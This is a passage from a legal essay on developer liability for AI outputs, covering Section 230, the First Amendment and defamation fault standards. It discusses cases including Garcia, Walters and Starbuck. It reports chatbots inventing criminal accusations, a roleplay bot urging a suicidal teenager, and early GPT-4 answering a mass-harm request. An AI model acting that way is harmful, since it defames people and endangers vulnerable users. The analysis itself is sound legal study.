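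AI companies have not consistently invoked Section 230. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* reports that OpenAI listed it as a defence in a case over the death of a 16-year-old, along with misuse and lack of causation. Defendants often list every defence they might later need, so this doesn't show that OpenAI expects to win on it. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, did not invoke Section 230 in *Garcia*, another case over a teenager's death, according to AI Standard of Care. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a possible test case, in which three teenagers in Tennessee allege that xAI's Grok chatbot turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material. The photographs came from outside xAI, but Grok allegedly made the unlawful alterations.

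A defamation case against Google may show how courts treat a more deliberate kind of shaping. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google engineered its model to be biased against him, and says the chatbot told him so, though a chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July the judge left this and other new questions about AI for later. If a company had trained its model to defame someone, that would fall within the exception for hard-coded answers that Miers recognised even when she favoured immunity.

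The lawyers Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen think courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset, according to a summary by Munger, Tolles & Olson (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026).

### Claims about design

A claimant can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how a service works instead of what it publishes. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, the state's highest court, allowed this in April 2026 in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The state alleged that Meta had designed Instagram to make children use it compulsively, through endless scrolling, automatic playback, disappearing posts and unpredictably timed notifications. It also accused Meta of misleading the public about Instagram's safety.

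Meta argued that the features could not addict anyone without users' posts to display. The judges said this was not enough, because a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable for disseminating information and the harm comes from what the information says. The state's claims didn't depend on what the posts said. The notifications and Meta's statements about safety also appeared to be Meta's own content. The court didn't decide whether Instagram had harmed anyone, or whether calling something a design defect is enough by itself to avoid Section 230.

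This reasoning could help someone who claims that a developer designed a chatbot to keep children talking late into the night, whatever the conversation was about. It wouldn't help Maria Holt, because her injury comes from what the chatbot said. She would still have to show that the accusation was the developer's own content.

Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, argues that the ruling severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts and perhaps eliminates it. "Eliminates" seems too strong, since the judges said companies remain immune for harm caused by the content of users' posts. Courts also differ on such cases. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a lawsuit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe. A federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred the claims, though the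 plaintiffs may revise them and try again.

Section 230 immunity may also have become less valuable in the western states, so a developer there that risks it by shaping a model may have less to lose. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses to apply Section 230 (Cope, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, 2026). The Massachusetts court had allowed such an appeal four months earlier. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), objects that the ruling reduces an immunity from lawsuits to a defence against liability. He argues that the main benefit of Section 230 is that it ends bad cases before they become expensive. Trial judges in the western states can still dismiss a claim early, but if one refuses,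 the company may have to go through the whole case before it can appeal.

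## Does the First Amendment protect outputs that a developer has shaped?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution may protect a developer from liability for a chatbot's answer if the answer counts as the developer's own expression. The amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Since 1964 the Supreme Court has applied it to private lawsuits too, because a court that orders someone to pay for their words is using government power. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a soldier's father sued members of a small church who had picketed near his son's funeral with hateful signs. Nobody doubted that the message was the picketers' own, but the Court held that the Constitution protected it, and the father recovered nothing.

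Unlike Section 230, which protects a company from claims over other people's words, the First Amendment also protects the company's own words. The protection varies with the kind of law and the kind of speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. Some kinds of speech, including defamation, get much less protection.

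### *Moody v. NetChoice*

The closest Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of situations the laws covered. But a majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The majority relied partly on *Hurley* (1995), in which the organisers of a Boston parade won the right to exclude a gay, lesbian and bisexual group because the choice of marchers affects what a parade conveys.

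Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation. If people at a platform decide to remove posts that support some position and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects the removal because the algorithm carries out their choice. Barrett was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked about owners who "hand the reins" to an AI tool by telling a language model to remove hateful content and letting it determine what is hateful. Volokh (2024) notes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that three other justices raised a similar doubt, because programmers often don't understand why their models decide as they do. So four of the nine justices have raised the question, but none has answered it.

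Barrett's distinction suggests that shaping a model could strengthen its developer's constitutional defence. A developer that writes down which positions its model should take resembles the people who chose what to remove, whereas one that releases a base model has left more of the choice to the machine.

### Fine-tuning as editing

Volokh compares an AI company to a newspaper publisher. A publisher hires reporters and sets workplace procedures, and the paper's contents are the publisher's speech even though it didn't write each article. He thinks the same analysis should apply to an AI company that exerts its influence by selecting data and fine-tuning a model with human feedback. His argument is stronger for a model that a company has customised for a purpose than for the general model it is built on.

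Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, who warned that shaping could weaken a developer's immunity, similarly suggested in a 2023 essay with Volokh that in many common cases a model's outputs are its creators' speech, according to Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. The two positions are consistent because a company with more influence over the words has a weaker claim that they came from someone else and a stronger claim that they are its own expression.

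Several advocacy groups argued that the First Amendment protects such outputs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death. FIRE (2025), a free speech organisation, told the court that developers train and fine-tune models through "indisputably expressive decisions". Drawing on *Hurley*, it argued that a model's output must be expressive because the choice of training material and feedback changes what the model produces. But changing an output isn't enough to make it expressive. An engineer's decisions change how a car sounds, for example, without making the engine noise a message from the engineer.

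EFF, a digital rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a joint brief (EFF, 2025) that lists model specifications, reinforcement learning and system prompts as forms of developer expression. In their example, a company might tell its raters to reward answers that agree with the scientific consensus on climate change and penalise answers that deny it, or the reverse. Either way, the company has chosen a position on a public controversy and trained the model to state it.

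Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, goes further in *AI + 1A* and calls a company's choices of training data, alignment goals and guardrails editorial. Barthold argues that a human choice anywhere in the process is enough for First Amendment protection if the end product is expressive. Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land, but nobody doubts that the Constitution protects his paintings. On this view a base model's outputs would be protected too, because somebody chose its training data. Shaping the model's values would make the developer's claim easier to prove but wouldn't be necessary.

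Barthold's main example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 generated pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. He argues that people were angry with Google because they understood that it controlled the opinions its model expressed. The episode shows that the public attributes a model's outputs to its maker, but it is weaker evidence that Google was expressing an opinion. Google had presumably steered Gemini towards diversity, but it surely did not mean to claim that Nazi soldiers were Black, and it soon paused the feature because of inaccuracies.

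### The user's right to receive information

A separate argument for protection is based on the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on the rights of Americans who wanted to read foreign communist propaganda when it struck down a law under which the post office held back such mail unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Volokh considers this the strongest reason to protect AI outputs. He points out that living people have a right to read Aristotle even though dead authors have no constitutional rights.

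Listeners' First Amendment rights do not depend on whether a developer has shaped the model. Someone who asks a base model about abortion has the same interest in the answer as someone who asks a heavily shaped assistant. Users also need not bring the case themselves. Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which a bookseller successfully challenged a rule that made him liable for every obscene book in his shop, including those he had never examined. The Court reasoned that the rule would lead him to stock fewer books, so his customers would lose access to lawful ones. A chatbot company could make the same argument about its own customers. Volokh adds that people also use AI for their own writing, so restricting the tool can burden their speech, as restricting cameras would.

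A listener's right may give a company weaker protection than a speaker's right, and nobody has a right to receive libel. Salib accepts that users have a constitutional interest in what a model tells them, but argues that courts should apply more lenient tests than strict scrutiny to laws that burden that interest.

### A machine that can say almost anything

Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech. He is mainly defending safety laws, such as a ban on releasing models that supply the formula for a new chemical weapon, but his reasoning would also weaken a developer's First Amendment defence in a lawsuit.

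Salib begins with what developers are trying to do. The creator of a video game about a border guard in a dictatorship designs it to convey a message about tyranny, but the creators of a general language model want it to discuss nearly everything. Salib got GPT-4 to describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which he doubts that anyone at OpenAI had a message to convey. Models also give opinions that their makers reject, and the makers usually don't regard this as a failure. When a model and its maker do agree, Salib treats it as a coincidence, like a stopped watch showing the right time twice a day.

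Salib then considers a Buddhist developer who trains a model to hold Buddhist values. He argues that the model will still talk about the weather, mathematics and the Beatles, and that most of what it says will have nothing to do with the developer's beliefs. He compares this to raising a child. A mother who teaches her daughter to be kind has influenced the girl's remark "I love Aunt Jennifer", but the remark isn't the mother's statement, and the mother may dislike Jennifer. Salib allows that rating or fine-tuning a model might itself be expressive, but says this wouldn't make the model's later outputs the developer's speech.

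Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at intent. A strip of black cloth is not speech until someone uses it to convey something, such as by wearing it as an armband to protest against a war. They argue that a large general model has no intentions and that its developer intends no particular output, so there is no speech to protect. They also think users have no right to receive the output as speech. They would still have courts apply a weak form of heightened scrutiny when a restriction on AI affects what people can later say.

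They also point out that companies disown their models' answers. Google, for instance, said that suggestions from Gemini in its office software don't represent its views and that nobody should attribute them to Google. Such a notice is hard to reconcile with a company's later claim in court that the answers are its own expression.

Parts of their argument are out of date. They write that generative AI cannot make significant innovations or offer ideas beyond its training, but AI systems have since proved major open conjectures. Those proofs weaken the claim that AI outputs add nothing to the exchange of ideas, which matters for listeners' rights. The proofs don't show that a developer meant to say what its model said. If anything, a proof is harder to describe as the company's message when nobody at the company could have written it.

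### Do specifications supply a message?

Salib's argument that developers only build a machine that can say anything is harder to sustain when a company publishes a detailed specification of what its model should say and refuse to say. Salib could reply that specifications mostly contain general values, like the Buddhist developer's, and leave the wording to the model.

His reply works for some outputs better than others:

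- **A refusal to write racist propaganda.** The company wrote the rule, can predict roughly what the model will say and agrees with it.
- **An answer that affirms human-caused climate change.** If the company trained for that position, as in EFF's example, the answer conveys a view that the company chose.
- **A description of the corn rootworm.** A rule that the model should be accurate affects the answer, but the company has no view of its own about rootworms.
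- **The false accusation against Maria Holt.** In the invented example, the developer of the heavily shaped assistant had trained it not to make such accusations, so this answer contradicts the company's stated wishes.

The first two look much more like the developer's speech than the other two. Atkinson and colleagues accept that a model's outputs are more likely to gain some protection the more its developer directs it, but they would require direction towards a particular output and wouldn't count an insignificant filter.

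Salib may also demand too specific a message. The Supreme Court protected the Boston parade even though it had no single theme. A newspaper's misprint is still the newspaper's speech. A court that followed these examples could treat every output of a shaped assistant, including its mistakes, as part of one edited product.

If courts decide output by output instead, shaping will mostly protect the answers a company intended. People rarely have grounds to sue over those, but governments may object to them. Missouri's attorney general, for example, questioned AI companies about chatbots that ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Such a ranking is an opinion, and if there were evidence that a company had trained its chatbot to favour it, the ranking would more clearly be the company's speech and Missouri would find it harder to punish the company for it.

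### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional or real people. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, at age 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on it within a couple of months and felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family, and a therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 he told the character that he could "come home right now", and it urged him to. He died by suicide moments later. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services to the company.

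The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took Garcia's allegations as true, as the rules require at that stage. Judge Anne Conway first held that the company could rely on its users' rights to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men who could not buy the beer under it.

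The company then had to show that its chatbots' output was speech. It compared the chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, but Conway replied that it had to explain the similarity and had not. Quoting Barrett, she thought the output seemed closer to decisions made by an AI tool itself than to an algorithm carrying out a human choice. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, so she let most of the case continue, including product claims about the app's design.

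TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had filed a brief on the opposite side from FIRE and EFF. It argued that the outputs lacked human intent and expressive purpose, and urged the judge not to dismiss the case before the parties gathered evidence.

Conway's reliance on Barrett is open to criticism because Barrett was discussing AI that removes other people's posts, and she said only that the constitutional analysis "might" differ. Goldman, a law professor, objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is speech, and that the real uncertainty is who is speaking. Other judges are divided on automated expression. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, which concerned claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, a federal court in Illinois held that the First Amendment applied because humans had developed the algorithms and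 intended the words and images they generated. Barthold lists two other courts, including the Ninth Circuit, that have followed Barrett's remarks.

Conway's ruling gives little guidance on whether shaping an output makes it the developer's speech, because the defendants didn't argue that it does. As FIRE observed, they relied only on users' rights. To hold the defendants responsible, Garcia had alleged in her complaint that they "design, program, train, operate, and control" every character. FIRE cited that allegation to make the argument the defendants hadn't, that the characters' words were the company's protected expression.

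Conway declined to send the question to an appeals court. The case later settled, reportedly along with similar suits in several states, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. No appeals court reviewed her ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it.

### *Anderson v. TikTok* and the trade with immunity

A company that claims an output as its own expression may lose Section 230 immunity for it. In the leading example, *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of a dangerous "blackout challenge" to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died attempting it. Someone else had made the video, so TikTok invoked Section 230. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's selection of posts is its own expression, TikTok's recommendation was TikTok's own speech. Section 230 therefore didn't bar claims over the recommendation.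 The court suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video through a search.

Other courts have been more willing to grant immunity. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church attack alleged that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims, because sorting and arranging posts is part of what a publisher does. A New York appeals court rejected *Anderson* in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a group of lawsuits over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority warned that the Third Circuit's reasoning would make platforms liable for every libel their algorithms recommend, which would bring back the rule in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. It added that the companies would win either way, because Section 230 protected the recommendations if they were other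 people's content and the First Amendment protected them if they were the companies' own speech.

These courts disagree about cases in which a user wrote a post and a platform recommended it. The platform can plausibly say that the recommendation is its own expression and the post is not. A chatbot's newly written answer usually can't be divided this way, so a developer that calls the answer its own expression can hardly also say that someone else provided it.

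Still, the developer gives up little by making that choice, because it probably had no immunity for newly written text anyway. It has more to lose in a defamation case, where the claimant must prove that the defendant published the statement. Goldman thinks this may explain why the defendants in *Garcia* focused on users' rights as listeners, which they could assert without saying who had published the content. But he thinks they gave up some of their best constitutional arguments by doing so, and confused the judge.

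The main theories lead to different results:

| Theory | Does shaping matter? | Effect on Section 230 | Effect on Holt's defamation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is the developer's expression | Yes, though choosing the data may be enough | Undermines immunity | Helps her show who published the accusation |
| Users have a right to receive the answer | No | Leaves the developer free to claim immunity | Does not protect a libel |
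| The answer is nobody's speech | Only if close direction could turn it into speech | Leaves the question open | Makes it doubtful that anyone defamed her |

### Which claims survive

A developer can be liable for defamation even if the First Amendment protects its model's outputs, subject to the rules on fault. In Volokh's example, which is very close to Maria Holt's case, a search engine's AI summary contains a damaging falsehood about someone the reader is thinking of hiring. One reader is enough for publication. Volokh rejects the argument that everyone knows a chatbot merely predicts words. The test in libel law is whether an ordinary reader would take the words as a statement of fact, and AI companies advertise their models' accuracy and exam results.

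A developer that warns users the model makes mistakes is disowning the model's answers, which could weaken the developer's claim to free speech without protecting it from a libel suit. Holt never agreed to the terms of use, and courts have long held people liable for repeating an accusation even when they call it a rumour.

The theory that AI outputs are nobody's speech could hurt Holt. FIRE argues that if an output isn't speech, it can't be defamatory, since defamation requires a false statement. Atkinson and colleagues quote the legal scholar Dan Burk, who doubts that any of the machine, the user or the developer is a speaker and accepts something like that result. A court could avoid it by holding that the developer published the accusation under libel law, whether or not the First Amendment generally protects its model's outputs. Otherwise Holt would need another kind of claim, and product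 liability law has traditionally offered little remedy for harm to reputation.

Constitutional protection would matter much more in a case like Garcia's. FIRE cites decades of decisions in which courts refused to hold broadcasters, game designers and musicians liable for work that allegedly led someone to violence or self-harm. In one, a Florida court rejected a claim that television had addicted a boy to violence and caused him to commit it. A speaker can be liable for inciting unlawful violence, but the claimant must generally show that the speaker intended it. That would be very hard to prove against a company that did not script its model's words. Barthold suggests that a claimant might succeed by showing that a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide, but he thinks the standard of proof should be high.

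The older cases aren't a perfect match because a television programme is the same for every viewer, while Character.AI's chatbot answered one boy's messages about his own life. A court could reasonably find that a company owes more care to someone its product responds to individually, even if the responses are speech. It could also separate the chatbot's words from design features such as the lack of age checks, as Conway did, although Goldman argues that an app's design is also part of its developer's expression.

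## Can safety work be used to prove that a developer knew of a danger?

In the United States, a developer that publishes a false accusation is liable for defamation only if it was at fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who sues. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite is not required. The Court soon extended the rule to public figures, and in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) it described a reckless defendant as one who had serious doubts about the truth and published anyway. The claimant must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

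Private individuals have less to prove. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), each state can choose its own standard for them as long as it requires some fault, and most states chose negligence. To get punitive damages, they still have to prove actual malice if the statement concerned a public matter.

Maria Holt, the bookkeeper in the invented example, would therefore have to show only that the developer was careless, while a politician would have to show what somebody at the company knew or suspected. Scholars' worry that safety work creates evidence of knowledge applies most directly to the politician's case, though a memo in which the company predicted the harm would also help Holt.

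### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes and campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a group both men had ties to. ChatGPT answered that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters was not a party to the lawsuit and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl was suspicious from the start because the lawsuit was more recent than the training data for his version of ChatGPT, and within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false.

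Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and tried to use its precautions as evidence against it. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his argument that it was "hard to imagine a case where the defendant showed more awareness" of spreading false information, since OpenAI kept telling users that ChatGPT was unreliable. He also complained that OpenAI would not say whether it had done anything to stop the model from repeating the false statement about him.

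Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after the parties gathered evidence but without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasons at length. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and the date of the lawsuit. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. Either the holding about the reader or the lack of damages would have been enough to defeat his claim, but Cason also considered fault.

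Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the model would make things up. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise a developer would have to pay for every error "no matter the care it took", which would be strict liability. Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and that OpenAI had failed to do it, but he offered no evidence on either point.

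Cason treated Walters as a public figure, so Walters also had to prove actual malice. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company's efforts to reduce false answers were "industry-leading", and Walters did not contest this. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had "any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

General knowledge that a model makes mistakes was therefore not enough under either standard, and OpenAI's safety work helped its defence. A company that had done less to reduce errors and warned nobody would have been in a worse position. The think tank AEI concluded that the outcome encourages AI companies to be open about their products' problems.

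Other courts may give the ruling little weight because it comes from one state trial court and Walters had a weak case. An expert on his side might have identified a precaution that OpenAI had skipped. As the post on Eric Goldman's blog points out, judging developers by industry practice suits OpenAI, which largely sets that practice, better than it suits smaller companies. On the post's reading, Cason also implies that taking steps against false answers always rules out actual malice. That would go too far, because a company can work hard to reduce errors in general and still ignore one it knows about.

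ABA Journal reported that Walters's lawyer was considering their options, but the May 2025 judgment appears to be the latest ruling in the case.

### Wolf River and Starbuck

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence that readers believed a false claim about it and that it lost business. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts in late 2024. Some told the company they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. A regional contractor is also less likely than a national radio host to count as a public figure, and a private figure would need to prove only negligence.

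Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Google was at fault.

Robby Starbuck, the activist who says Google engineered its model to be biased against him, accepts for now that he is a public figure. His best evidence that Google knew of the problem is his own complaints. He says he publicly told Google and its chief executive in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and an invented conviction for assault.

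On 24 July 2026, the Delaware judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* denied Google's motion to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). Delaware's test at this stage is lenient, requiring only that success be possible, not probable. The court had not seen the letters to Google's lawyers, but Adams accepted that they might have identified the same 22 falsehoods, and that the people responsible for the AI's answers might have read the letters and done nothing although they could have acted. If Starbuck proved all of this, he would have evidence of actual malice.

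Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's own statements. He says it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust these statements from an AI that he says constantly lies about him. Adams declined to disregard them before seeing evidence, reasoning that the AI might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. That assumption is generous, because Starbuck himself says the system made up a criminal record for him.

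Google's records of how it shaped the model would be much better evidence. If its instructions to raters or its example answers singled out conservatives, they would strongly support Starbuck's case. If they were meant to stop the model from making unsupported accusations against anyone, they would help Google refute it. A developer without such records would find it harder to rebut such a claim.

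Google cited *Walters* and argued that its warnings to users ruled out malice. Adams replied that Cason had ruled after seeing the evidence, whereas nobody had yet established what Google's warnings said or who saw them. The plaintiffs' claims about what each company knew also differ, so the two rulings are compatible. Walters argued only that OpenAI knew in general that its model could make mistakes, while Starbuck says he told Google about the problem before the statements in his lawsuit appeared.

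Under a rule from *Sullivan*, a claimant must also show that the guilty state of mind is "brought home" to the individuals responsible for the publication. This is easy enough at a newspaper, where a reporter and an editor handled the story, but nobody at Google approved the sentences about Starbuck. Google argued that notice to its lawyers was not notice to those responsible. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers fell outside that group, since managing an AI tool is a team effort. Shaping could help a claimant here, because a developer with a team that writes rules about accusations has identifiable people to question, whereas the developer of a base model may have nobody whose job is to think about such answers. But the team's members will usually be able to say they were trying to prevent the accusation.

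### Test reports and complaints

Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. Henderson and colleagues describe it as widespread and say that researchers may try to get a model to produce false accusations against individuals. Developers sometimes publish what they find. For example, OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that early versions of GPT-4 would answer a request for ways to kill the most people with one dollar.

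The value of such records to a claimant depends on how specific they are and which standard applies. *Walters* and *Starbuck* suggest roughly the following:

| What the company has on file | In a negligence claim | In an actual malice claim |
|---|---|---|
| A general warning that the model makes mistakes | Shows some foresight and some care | Not enough by itself |
| A red-team report that the model invents accusations against private individuals | Shows that the harm was foreseeable, so the company's response matters | Weak evidence about any particular accusation |
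| A test that finds the same lie about one politician again and again | Strong evidence if the company did nothing | Strong evidence if the people responsible knew the result |
| A complaint that identifies the lie | Strong evidence about later answers | Strong evidence about later answers if it reached the people responsible |

The company's response to a safety report often matters more than the report itself. Suppose the developer of the heavily shaped assistant finds before release that the model invents a crime in response to one in 50 questions about private individuals. If the developer retrains the model until the rate falls to one in 10,000, the report helps to prove that it took care. If it releases the model unchanged to meet a deadline, Holt's lawyer will show the jury the report as evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

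A complaint also creates a different duty from a test. A test for false accusations can cover only a sample of names, and Holt's is unlikely to be among them. Once she writes in, the company can check her case in minutes. Stopping the model from repeating the accusation may be harder, since users can ask about her in many ways. But most companies could manage a crude fix, such as a filter that blocks accusations attached to her name.

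### Can a company avoid knowledge by not testing?

Running no tests gives a company little protection against a claim by a private individual, because negligence covers what a defendant should have known as well as what it knew. If most developers test their models for false accusations, a jury could find that a company fell below the industry standard by not doing so. Cason's reliance on industry practice helped OpenAI, but it would count against a company that ran no tests.

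When a public figure sues, however, a failure to investigate does not by itself amount to actual malice. The Supreme Court set a limit on this rule in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989). A newspaper had reported a woman's claim that a candidate for judge had offered her favours for helping to discredit his opponent. Its staff never interviewed her sister, who had witnessed the key conversations, or listened to a tape the candidate had given them. The Court upheld the verdict against the newspaper, saying that "purposeful avoidance of the truth" is different from a failure to investigate.

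In other areas of law, courts treat wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding knowledge of a fact, as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court set two requirements: the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A developer would be at serious risk under this approach if it cancelled its tests because they kept finding lies about a particular senator, or if it told its staff not to open complaints.

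A developer that never investigated is harder to hold liable. It may be almost certain that its model makes false statements about somebody, but it has no belief about the senator and has not deliberately avoided the truth about him. For public figures, then, scholars are right to worry that developers have an incentive not to investigate. That incentive is to avoid specific tests and neglect complaints, not to avoid shaping the model.

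### Later fixes and Rule 407

American evidence law has long faced a similar problem with repairs. If a landlord mends a broken stair after a tenant falls, a jury might take the repair as an admission that the stair was dangerous, and landlords who feared this might leave their stairs broken. For this reason, when someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a claimant from using it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

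The rule allows such evidence for other purposes. A claimant can use a later fix to contradict a witness. The claimant can also use it to prove that the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm, or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes the point.

As worded, the rule should apply when a developer retrains a model after an injury so that it stops giving the same kind of answer, or adds a new filter, system prompt or warning to users. The wording does not require any particular motive for the change, so a company might even claim protection for an ordinary upgrade that happened to reduce false accusations. A claimant would reply that an upgrade planned months before the injury isn't a response to it, and that excluding evidence of the upgrade would not encourage repairs.

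The protection has several gaps:

- **Earlier work.** The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. Most shaping happens before a model's release, so its records remain available to both sides.
- **Repeated harm.** Suppose the chatbot accuses Holt in March, the developer retrains it in April, and it accuses her again in May. The retraining is a later fix for the March accusation but not for the May one. In a claim about May, Holt could use it to show that the company already knew of the problem.
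- **Investigations.** Many courts protect the fix but not the inquiry that led to it. A report on why the model accused Holt could reach the jury even if the retraining did not.
- **Feasibility.** A developer that tells the jury nobody could have prevented the accusation invites Holt to show that it did so a month later.

The feasibility exception could matter to Google, which argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. If Google tells a jury that no fix was feasible, Starbuck may be able to introduce evidence of any fix it has since made. State courts use their own versions of the rule, and California's Supreme Court has held that the state's version doesn't apply to strict product liability claims.

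Even with these gaps, the rules favour a developer that acts on a complaint. Rule 407 often keeps evidence of the fix from the jury. A developer that does nothing has no such protection, and as Adams noted, courts have allowed juries to infer actual malice from a refusal to retract.

### Published promises

Developers can also face claims over what they say about their safety work. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. Under the Commission's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. These cases don't raise the question of whether a chatbot's answers are the company's own words, because the company wrote its advertising and model specification itself.

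A specification that the product doesn't follow may support such a claim, but much depends on the wording. "We train our model not to make unsupported accusations" is true if the company does the training, even if the model sometimes fails, whereas "Our model does not make unsupported accusations" is false if the model ever makes one. OpenAI and Anthropic both openly acknowledge that their models depart from their specifications, and OpenAI has published measurements of how often. The claim would be stronger against a company that never trained its model on a rule it had published, or that knew from its tests that the product routinely broke the rule and kept advertising it. The company might still answer that hardly any customers read specifications, so it misled nobody.

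Government lawsuits have focused on more visible promises. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing of its dangers. It quotes chief executive Sam Altman describing GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and objects that OpenAI's advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Walters, but a warning inside the product doesn't necessarily make up for an advertisement that omits it.

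The Florida Attorney General also cites the published "Model Specifications" as setting requirements for ChatGPT. The citation is there only to explain why a Florida court has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and is not itself an accusation that OpenAI broke its promises. The parents in *Raine*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, rely on the Model Spec more directly, in a case about ChatGPT's design.

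More states sued OpenAI in October, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana. They accuse the company of exposing vulnerable users to harmful conversations and dangerous medical advice (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arkansas, which alleges that OpenAI hid safety risks, is seeking $10,000 for each violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

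A developer can reduce this kind of risk by promising less, without shaping its model less. Shaping it less while making the same promises would increase the risk. The more plausible danger is that companies will publish vaguer specifications, or none, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell what values a model is supposed to have.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

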